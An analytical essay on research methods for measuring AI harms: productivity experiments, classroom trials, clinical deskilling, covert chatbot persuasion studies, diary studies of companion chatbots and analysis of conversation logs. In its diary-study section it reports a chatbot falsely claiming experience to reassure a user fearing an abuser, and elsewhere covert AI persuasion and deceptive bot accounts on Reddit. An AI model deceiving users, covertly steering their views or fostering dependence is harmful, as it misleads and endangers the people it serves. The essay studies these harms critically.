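*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) tries to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. The speedup was 6 percent across the whole sample, 12 percent for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25 percent for the developer who seemed to gain most. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the high end of those observed, which gave a speedup of roughly 20 percent. TFD chose values that leaned towards a large speedup, but still assumed that the missing tasks resembled some of the observed ones. Cutting a task from twenty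 hours to two would save 90 percent, far above these figures, and nobody knows how many such tasks the developers held back.

The same selection bias would be worse in a study of harm. People who depend on AI are the least likely to join an experiment that might randomly assign them to go without it, so a study of dependence could easily end up without them.

Researchers can get around the refusals by letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This design suits a developer deciding whether a new model adds risk beyond that of its previous model. But it can't measure the total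 effect of AI, and because everyone works on a set task, it is closer to an uplift trial than to a field experiment.

Surveys also avoid refusals, but they again rely on self-reports, which can be inaccurate. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers' estimates had been.

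### Learning with AI and taking the exam without it

Schools suit field experiments because students sit exams anyway and teachers can keep AI out of the room. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) used this to separate what students could do with AI from what they had learned. They ran the study at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with a GPT-4 chatbot, a second with a version that gave hints but not answers, and a third without AI.

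KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the chatbot group solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than the group without AI, and the hint group solved 127 percent more. On the test without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the students who had practised alone, and the hint group scored about the same as those students. A company looking only at its own logs would have seen students solving far more problems and concluded that both products were teaching them maths.

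*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that, in a trial of 839 students, the chatbot group scored 0.19 standard deviations below the control group. That difference would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. This is a real loss after only four sessions, though it sounds smaller than 17 percent.

The reason the hints prevented the loss is less certain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that trials of this kind randomise the interface and not what students do with it. Students with the ordinary chatbot probably copied answers that the others had to work out, but the experiment did not assign anyone to copy. A developer therefore can't assume that a product is safe because it has a "tutor mode".

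Later studies suggest that AI can sometimes improve learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* also describes a trial with 759 secondary students in Nigeria, where those who practised English with a chatbot gained 0.21 standard deviations on the regular school exam. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which covered 7,200 students over three semesters, students did better in supervised exams when their lecturers designed AI tools for their own courses. That trial tested the lecturers' effort together with the software, so it is weak evidence about what happens when students choose their own chatbot.

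*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that isolated one feature of a product. All 1,047 students, from ten high schools in Taipei, had the same lessons and the same chatbot. The only difference was whether an algorithm chose practice problems to suit each student. Students took the final exam without devices. Since nobody had to go without the chatbot, the researchers could randomise individual students and avoid the loss of statistical power that comes from randomising whole classes. However, this design cannot show whether the chatbot itself helps or harms.

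A natural experiment may be more informative about ordinary use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform, from almost three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that are easier and harder to hand to a chatbot, and students who work with and without supervision, and concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. This assumes that the different kinds of problems and settings would have followed similar trends without AI. However, the study captures what students do when no researcher has given them a tool, and its conclusion agrees with the result for the unrestricted chatbot in Turkey.

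The harm can also fall on people who don't use the tool. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a draft titled *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, about a spring 2025 experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the earlier Turkish study, thinks teachers may be letting AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input from them. A risk case has to include the students under "people exposed" to count the harm properly, even though only the teachers have accounts.

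### Losing a skill one already has

The school experiments concern skills that students fail to acquire. There is much less evidence that experienced professionals lose skills they already have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of doctors who perform colonoscopies in Poland.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Before the introduction, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648. The fall of 6 percentage points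 has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain some or all of the fall. The review mentions seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. The patient mix is a particular concern if doctors reserved the AI for patients they thought most likely to have adenomas. The patients examined without it would then have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors would have seemed less skilled even if their skill had not changed. Randomly choosing which procedures go without AI after the tool is introduced would rule out that explanation. Randomising the order in which hospitals receive the tool would account for seasonal variation, but it would require many more than four hospitals.

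A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, follows doctors over time and compares those with different levels of experience. It measures how often they find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure Norway's national registry already uses. Using a registry measure makes larger studies practical, but this one only approximates the adenoma rate because not every polyp is an adenoma.

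Even if the Polish figure is right, the harm to patients depends on how often doctors work without the AI. If a hospital did one in five colonoscopies without it, a 6-point fall in detection would mean about 12 more patients with missed adenomas per 1,000 colonoscopies. Any extra adenomas found with the AI would have to be weighed against those misses.

### Persuasion in one conversation and over eight weeks

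Persuasion research offers the clearest comparison between the lab and the field. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) first reports that AI changed people's opinions more than even champion debaters did. It then tests whether AI can also persuade people to donate money. Paid participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or with an AI about something unrelated. Each could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

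The donations were real but were made in an artificial setting. The participants had agreed to a conversation, which typically lasted ten minutes, and the money was a bonus they had just received. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered them a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited American voters to use it for everyday purposes. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. In one group, of 1,422 people, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them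 also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question as a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, and estimated a covert effect of 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7) and an open effect of 21 points.

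### Why the lab result did not carry over

To change someone's mind, a message has to reach them and they have to accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, argued that estimates of AI's political influence must include both steps. A lab experiment ensures that the message reaches people by paying them to have the conversation.

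Limited reach explains part of the tenfold gap between the two. In the field experiment, assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who met its argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of assignment by 0.51, as in the example of the coding assistant, gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people the argument reached. Limited reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of about five is the gap between 0.068 and 0.36, so the argument had little effect even on people who received it.

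One likely reason is that the covert argument was short. In a typical covert conversation where basic income came up, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over humans seemed to come from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation. When they limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A covert persuader has to give up that advantage, because users will soon suspect a chatbot that answers a question about rent with a long list of facts on basic income. Even the restrained version made users slightly more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

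Timing probably also explains some of the gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people had encountered the covert argument days or weeks before the final survey. Persuasion fades with time, and in the opinion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. Among people whose chats had offered an opening to bring up basic income within a day of the final survey, the covert chatbot's effect was 0.099, nearly three times the overall figure. That comparison is not randomised, because people's own behaviour determined who was in the group. Velez and colleagues also dropped a survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 effect would have lasted.

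There is no sign that repetition made up for weak messages. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier chats to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot to make its argument. The third with the most predicted openings encountered the argument 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. The experiment shows that opportunities for covert argument are scarce, but with so few exposures it can't show what an argument every day would do.

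The real reach of such a scheme could be even lower, because the study paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered basic income, so the researchers also added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, which raised the share to 60 percent. But a determined company could train its model to persuade instead of only instructing it to, or have it argue more often and accept the risk of detection. The participants were also unusual. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand.

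For a risk case about a company that secretly steers its users, the field estimate is a much better starting point than the lab evidence, but a small effect can still matter at scale. If the estimate held for 10 million voters, 1 percentage point would be 100,000 votes, and the interval would run from 160,000 votes in the wrong direction to 370,000 in the intended one. For romance fraud, the lab evidence may be more relevant. The fraudster starts the conversation, and a victim who believes in the relationship may keep it going for hours, so getting the message through is less of an obstacle and persuasiveness should matter more.

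### Consent and deception

A persuasion experiment is less realistic if participants know what it is about. Velez and colleagues told people when they enrolled that they might encounter persuasive information, but not on what subject. The warning may have put some of them on guard, so covert persuasion could have a somewhat larger effect on people who get no warning.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without users' consent. People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments under invented identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers first used another model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their past posts. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and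 its moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended. The moderators made it public in April 2025.

The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to respect the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. After the protests, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

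The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the study unrealistic, and that society needs to know what real manipulators could do. They have a point, since manipulators don't ask permission. But the deception did not produce very good evidence. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did, but they had not randomly assigned posters to hear from a human or an AI, and their measure was a public token that posters award to a comment that has changed their view. The later experiment by Velez and colleagues also shows that researchers can study covert persuasion among people who have agreed to take part.

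People on the forum thought they were discussing sexual violence, race and other painful subjects with other people. A debriefing can correct a false claim, but it can't restore their belief that a real survivor answered them. Forum members who never replied to a bot also lost some reason to trust each other.

Consent doesn't remove every problem. In a pilot for the basic-income experiment, Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health, and instructed it to stop if anyone showed distress. Eight weeks after they removed the instruction, those participants were still somewhat less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. Researchers who plan to leave people with a one-sided view of a health question should also plan to correct it.

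### What researchers may not randomise

Researchers may not assign people to a condition that they have good reason to expect will cause serious or lasting harm. They cannot give AI to a random half of a fraud gang and measure the victims' losses, because the victims have not consented. Nor can they run such experiments on real attempts to make a weapon, or on covert campaigns in a close election, where the outcome binds people outside the study. Researchers have randomly assigned adults to use companion chatbots, but they could not assign a suicidal teenager to one with its safeguards switched off.

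Researchers can study some of these harms experimentally if they randomise protection instead. A bank could show a new scam warning to a random half of its customers while everyone keeps the existing safeguards, then compare the two groups' losses. A chatbot company could test a reminder to take a break in the same way. This is defensible while nobody knows whether the measure works, and the researchers should stop early if it clearly does. Such an experiment estimates how much harm the measure prevents, which is needed when a risk case relies on a safeguard to lower the estimated risk. It does not measure the total harm from AI, because both groups are still exposed to it.

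## Following individual users with diary studies

In a diary study, people who already use a chatbot every day record their experiences as they go. The method suits harms that build up over many ordinary conversations, such as loneliness or attachment to the chatbot. It also lets researchers study dependence without deliberately causing it, which would be unethical.

### Setting up a diary

Researchers first decide what should prompt an entry. They can ask for one after a particular event, such as a conversation with a chatbot. This produces fresh, detailed accounts of the conversations but no information about days without one. An app can also prompt participants at random moments, a technique called experience sampling. Random prompts give a fair picture of ordinary life but usually miss something that happens once a fortnight. An entry at the end of each day covers uneventful days too,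 but a person's mood that evening can affect how they describe what happened earlier. A study of companion chatbots could combine a longer entry after each chat with two or three questions every evening.

The right length for a diary study depends on how fast the harm develops. Two weeks covers each day of the week twice and is short enough for most people to tolerate, but it won't reveal a loss of skill that takes a year. If the aim is to see how individuals change, the number of entries per person matters as much as the number of people, because a researcher with only three entries from someone can hardly tell a typical day from an unusual one.

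Payment keeps participants filling in their diaries, but it can also change how they use AI. If researchers pay for every entry about a chat, participants have a reason to start more chats. It is safer to pay them for answering the evening questions, whether or not they used AI that day.

Many researchers also interview participants afterwards and collect their chat transcripts. Matching each diary entry to its transcript shows whether the chatbot wrote what the person remembers, but both records need a timestamp. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by users of two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI. Of the 167 people who agreed to donate, 37 supplied only screenshots of fragments, and only 63 of the other 130 had files with usable timestamps. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by asking participants to paste the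 chat into each entry.

### Separating differences between people from changes within them

Suppose heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users. Lonely people may use chatbots more, heavier use may leave a person feeling lonelier, or both may be true. The first explanation is about differences between people, while the second is about how one person changes from day to day.

In the invented data below, three people report their minutes of chatbot use and rate their loneliness from 0 to 10 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday evening. The two versions of the data have the same minutes but different loneliness ratings.

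| Person | Minutes of use | Loneliness, version A | Loneliness, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 20, 30 | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ben | 40, 50, 60 | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Chloe | 70, 80, 90 | 9, 8, 7 | 7, 8, 9 |

A survey on Tuesday alone would give identical results in both versions, with heavier users lonelier by one point for every ten minutes of use. But in version A, each person feels a point less lonely for every extra ten minutes, while in version B they feel a point lonelier. The chatbot might be comforting lonely people in version A and harming them in version B.

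To separate the patterns, an analyst splits each day's use into two parts:

use on a given day = the person's average use + that day's departure from the average

Ben's 60 minutes on Wednesday are his average of 50 plus a departure of 10. Both parts then go into one equation:

Lᵢₜ = a + B × Mᵢ + W × (Uᵢₜ − Mᵢ) + vᵢ + eᵢₜ

L is the loneliness of person i on day t, U is that person's use on that day, and M is the person's average use. B measures how much lonelier people with higher average use are, and W how much lonelier a person is on days of heavier use. The constant a sets the starting level, v is how much a person's general loneliness differs from what their average use would predict, and e covers whatever else happened that day. B is 0.1 points per minute in both versions, while W is −0.1 in version A and +0.1 in version B. An analyst who pooled all nine entries in version A without separating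 B from W would get +0.08 and miss that every person was less lonely on days of heavier use.

Comparing each person only with themselves rules out confounding by stable differences between people, such as shyness or having few friends, but not by things that change from day to day. After an argument with a partner, for example, someone may both feel lonely and talk to a chatbot for two hours. Bedtime entries about the whole day also don't show whether the loneliness or the chatting came first. Analysts often deal with this by testing whether today's use predicts tomorrow's loneliness, after adjusting for today's loneliness.

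In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) looked for effects in both directions over a much longer period, following more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increased social use of chatbots predicted greater emotional isolation four months later, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. That result depended on a single question about isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger than the evidence for the reverse.

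Too few measurements can make this kind of analysis impossible. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports a study in which researchers questioned students three times. The model that separates stable differences between people from changes within a person failed to reach a solution, so the researchers had to interpret a simpler model that mixes the two.

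### Two weeks of emotional support from AI

In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) used a diary to study why people trust AI for emotional support. They recruited adults who already used generative AI this way at least weekly and took no mental health medication. Of the 178 people who expressed interest, 61 were eligible, 32 began the study and 24 finished it.

For two weeks, participants filled in an online form within a few hours of each supportive conversation. They described what had led them to the AI, what they felt and why they stopped, and rated their satisfaction and trust. They could also paste in the chat. The researchers required at least three entries, sent reminders every two to four days, and gave vouchers of £30 to £39 depending on the number of entries. One researcher then interviewed all 24 participants for 25 to 75 minutes each.

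This produced 92 entries and 75 transcripts. The data can describe episodes but can't support the equation above, because there are fewer than four entries per person and none for days without a chat.

All 24 participants valued the convenience of AI, and 22 said their mood improved over a conversation. Yet 12 worried about flattery, addiction or isolation. Nine had started with ordinary tasks and drifted into emotional support, some by accident. Eleven said their use became more frequent or felt closer as their trust grew, and one of them, after six months, was starting chats almost automatically as "an emotional dump". Much of this history comes from the interviews and so depends on memory, as two weeks was too short to observe these changes directly.

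The reported improvements in mood may also be overstated, because participants described their earlier feelings only after the conversation had ended, and relief may have made the earlier distress seem worse. Short-term relief also does not imply a lasting benefit. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that a supportive chatbot appeared to ease negative mood in a trial with first-year university students. But the Association for Psychological Science reports that the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing a journal did, and less than texting with another student.

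The diaries of Volpato and colleagues' 24 participants showed how trust in AI changed from one conversation to the next, which a single survey would probably have missed. A survey could have found that most participants felt better after talking to AI and that half had worries about it. One participant wrote in a second entry that the AI's replies felt disconnected, then rewrote the AI's instructions and reported feeling "more seen" in the third entry. Volpato and colleagues found that 17 participants had learned to shape the AI's replies in such ways. This suggests that trust can grow because people have adjusted the AI to suit them, whether or not its advice has improved.

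The transcripts revealed details that a satisfaction rating would not. AI messages averaged 266 words, and users' messages averaged 38. The AI repeatedly reminded twelve participants that it would always be there, and participants often gave its constant availability as a reason for relying on it. In one chat, a participant feared that an abusive relative would find them. The AI answered that it had seen many people in that situation and that none of their abusers had found them. It had no such experience, and a reassured user might have dropped a sensible precaution.

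### Adding a comparison group

A diary can't show how the same people would have felt without a chatbot, so some researchers combine repeated measurement with random assignment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an early example from MIT and OpenAI, reports a study in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to spend, so the extra time may not have been the cause. No group went without a chatbot, so the study could not show the effect of having one.

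In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or, as a control, to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants submitted daily screenshots as proof and completed surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. However, a simple comparison of groups this small reliably detects only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

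The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and on day 14, but the difference had disappeared by day 21, so a two-week study would have reached a different finding. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones, but a separate scale of social health showed no such pattern. Like METR's programmers, they may have misjudged how AI had affected them. Four weeks after the study, 22 percent of those who replied from the chatbot group had kept using the chatbot, compared with 62 percent for the word games. This counts against the idea that almost anyone who tries a companion chatbot will find it hard to stop, though people who seek one out may respond differently from people paid to try one.

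*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether users grow closer to a chatbot that has personal information about them. The study analysed 992 people who each talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot kept nothing between sessions, another's used summaries of earlier conversations, and a third's used a profile built from a survey. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session, at about the same rate in all three groups. Without the first group, the researchers might have credited personalisation with an effect that came from repeated use. Everyone used AI, so the design can't show whether five daily conversations with a person would have had the same effect.

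The conversation logs again differed from what people reported. Users of the chatbot with summaries increased their rate of disclosing personal details faster than the group without personalisation, but they did not rate their conversations as more intimate. This comparison was exploratory and one of many in the study, so another team should repeat it before a developer relies on it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages. On eleven days, participants answered brief questions about their mood, work and contact with other people.

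Two weeks without AI lowered loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. More human contact may explain this. In the daily entries, the two-week group reported interacting with more people, and the gap widened over the fortnight. Some participants wrote that they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. The result doesn't contradict the one from Replika, because using a new companion for ten minutes a day is very different from giving up every AI assistant one already uses. But only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week could join, which probably kept out those who depend on it most.

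### How diaries fail

People tend to skip diary entries when they are doing worst. Suppose someone's loneliness score is 4 on twenty days and 9 on five others, but they skip the diary on four of the five bad days. Their entries average 4.2, while their true average is 5. If the bad days were also days of heavy use, the diary will also obscure the link between heavy use and loneliness.

Dropout causes the same problem on a larger scale. Guingrich and Graziano analysed only people who finished, as did Akbulut and colleagues, so their results leave out anyone who quit because the chatbot upset them. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 85.9 percent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3 percent of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group stood to earn $80 for giving up AI and the one-day group less than $6. The study's statistical correction assumes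 that the information already collected accounts for who left, so it would fail if people left because they had become lonelier since their last survey. Researchers can reduce the problem by offering a one-question entry for bad days and calling anyone who misses two entries in a row. A usage log also helps because it keeps recording after a participant stops making entries.

Keeping a diary can also change the behaviour it records. Someone who has to explain every evening why they spent three hours with a chatbot may start to cut down. In the student trial, writing a journal reduced loneliness as much as the chatbot did, so a diary about chatbot use could have an effect as large as the one researchers want to measure. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, both groups reported less problematic AI use at the follow-up, including people who had given up AI for only a day. Weeks of questions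 may have made them more careful, though other explanations are possible. Researchers can check for this by giving a random part of the sample only the first and last surveys.

People may write differently to a chatbot if they know a researcher will read the conversation. Guingrich and Graziano therefore waited until the end of the study to ask for permission to collect the chats. But people with the most revealing conversations can then refuse.

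Diary studies usually have small samples, which matters most for rare, severe harms. If a harm affects one user in 1,000, a study of 24 people has a 2.4 percent chance of including even one case. A study of 992 has a 63 percent chance, provided it recruits vulnerable people as readily as others. A risk case needs other evidence for such harms, such as the reports of delusions that users and their families volunteer.

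Offenders will not keep diaries for researchers, because they have no reason to create a dated record of their crimes, and any who agreed to would be hard to believe. The people fraudsters contact are a more promising source. If 500 bank customers noted every evening how many suspicious messages they had received, researchers could see whether attempts rose after a new model came out. The counts would leave out the most convincing messages, because customers would not recognize them as suspicious.

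### When an entry reveals a crisis

A diary entry may describe suicidal thoughts, violence at home or delusions. Before the first entry arrives, researchers should decide who will read the entries and how soon, and tell participants plainly so that nobody mistakes the diary for a helpline. A team that reads entries once a week should not ask about suicidal thoughts every day.

The diary form can show local crisis numbers as soon as someone reports being in danger, but a person also has to respond. A trained staff member, with a clinician on call, should contact the participant the same day, ask directly about immediate danger, and help them reach care or call the emergency services. Staff need a current phone number and address for everyone in the study, and the consent form should explain when staff will break confidentiality. Staff should read pasted transcripts just as promptly, because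 people may tell a chatbot things they leave out of the diary.

Researchers should never withhold help to protect a comparison between groups. If they step in, they should record when they did so and, if the participant agrees, keep the earlier entries. Deleting the whole diary would remove the kind of case that a study of harm needs to count.

Screening lowers the chance of a crisis but doesn't remove it. Volpato and colleagues excluded people taking mental health medication, but the participant who feared an abusive relative still passed. Strict screening also weakens the research because it excludes some of the people most likely to come to harm.

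### What diaries add to a risk case

Diaries are most useful for describing how a harm develops. In the two-week study, some participants started by asking general-purpose assistants everyday questions and later used them for emotional support. The participants who became less lonely without AI had used it mainly for practical tasks. A risk case that counts only users of companion apps as "people exposed" would leave out both groups. Diaries can show whom to count and which patterns to look for in conversation logs, but they can't show how many people are exposed.

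These studies also show when to measure effects. Akbulut and colleagues saw closeness rise within five days, whereas the wish for company in the Replika study appeared by day 7 and had faded by day 21. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had given up AI for two weeks felt more competent and autonomous than the one-day group, but only at a follow-up two weeks later. A developer that checks on users only in the first week after a release could therefore mistake a passing effect for a lasting one or miss a delayed one.

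The evidence on who is vulnerable is less settled. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a possible cycle in which people with few social ties turn to intense companion use, see others even less and grow lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which measured users' well-being at two points in time, also links sustained use to less human contact and, through that, to lower well-being. But *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a one-off survey in Guangzhou, found that people who used AI for company were less lonely, and that the difference was larger among those with weaker human ties. That survey can't separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who choose it. Guingrich and Graziano found no larger reported effects among 31 psychologically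 vulnerable chatbot users than among 47 others, but these groups were too small to rule out a real difference.

Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while hours of daily use made no difference. If this finding replicates, a company that sends warnings only to its heaviest daily users will miss many of the people affected. Testing it properly would take a much larger study, because detecting a difference in effect between two equal halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

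## Measuring harm in records of real conversations

Diary studies are usually too small to catch rare harms, but a developer's conversation logs may contain thousands of cases. Finding them means searching millions of chats about homework and code, and few users would want company staff to read theirs. Several developers now have a language model do the reading. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to do this in 2024, because people use chatbots in too many ways for safety testing before release to cover them all. The company has since renamed it Anthropic Insights.

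In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Clio to look for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, might weaken people's ability to think and act for themselves. Their study includes every stage of a log analysis and reports each in enough detail for outsiders to judge it.

### Choosing something a transcript can show

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

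A transcript rarely shows whether a user has been disempowered, because it doesn't show what the user values or does next. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates a risk even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest. They defined three kinds of potential and rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

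| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | Claude confirms a delusion or makes information up |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude |
| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates significant but isolated decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life |

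They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis.

The meaning of the final numbers depends on these definitions. For example, the severe level of reality distortion covers both confirming a user's belief in a government plot and inventing a fact, which could do very different amounts of damage. Outright invention was rare in the data, so this is less of a problem than it could have been.

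### From 1.5 million conversations to a few summaries

The team randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. This method gives more weight to people who have more conversations. If 990 people have one conversation a week and ten people have 99 each, half of all conversations come from 1 percent of users. Multiplying a rate per conversation by the number of users therefore doesn't give the number of people exposed, which a risk case may need. The sample also covers only one week, and the mix of topics changes over the year. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which analyses a year of ChatGPT conversations, found that questions about schoolwork fall by half over the winter break.

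Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, then filtered out conversations with no bearing on disempowerment, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233, or about 7 percent. In a test on 5,000 other conversations, it wrongly discarded 12 percent of those that the full analysis would have rated moderate or severe on any scale. It also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, since the team did not think Claude should empower such users. This makes sense for a study of harm to users, but it means the results do not cover fraudsters.

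A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation on all seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential for harm, it also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret.

To check the model's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on the same scales, which gave 350 ratings. The model matched the person exactly 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because, on a four-level scale, a classifier that always answered "mild" would come within one level of everything except the severe cases. Confusing moderate with severe also counts as a success, although a count of severe cases depends on telling them apart. The 50 conversations are a poor guide to the model's accuracy on ordinary traffic because they were all in English and came from users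 who had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and the team had deliberately included extra severe cases.

In the last stage, Opus 4.5 described the relevant behaviour in each conversation. Software converted each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions had similar numbers, and grouped the descriptions into clusters. A language model then summarised each cluster, with illustrative phrases but no exact quotations.

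The summaries exposed a mistake that the agreement scores had not. The team had designed one scale to catch users who treat Claude as an authority, but it also flagged users who did the reverse and made Claude call them "Master". This reversal was the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations clustered for that scale.

Clusters are much less reliable for counting. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Clio's summaries tend to overstate problems, partly because its instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. The summaries may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without hedging as "overconfidence". A model asked to name a fault in every conversation will find one, so researchers should let it answer "nothing notable". Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters.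 Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using clusters to understand what each category contains.

### What the disempowerment study found

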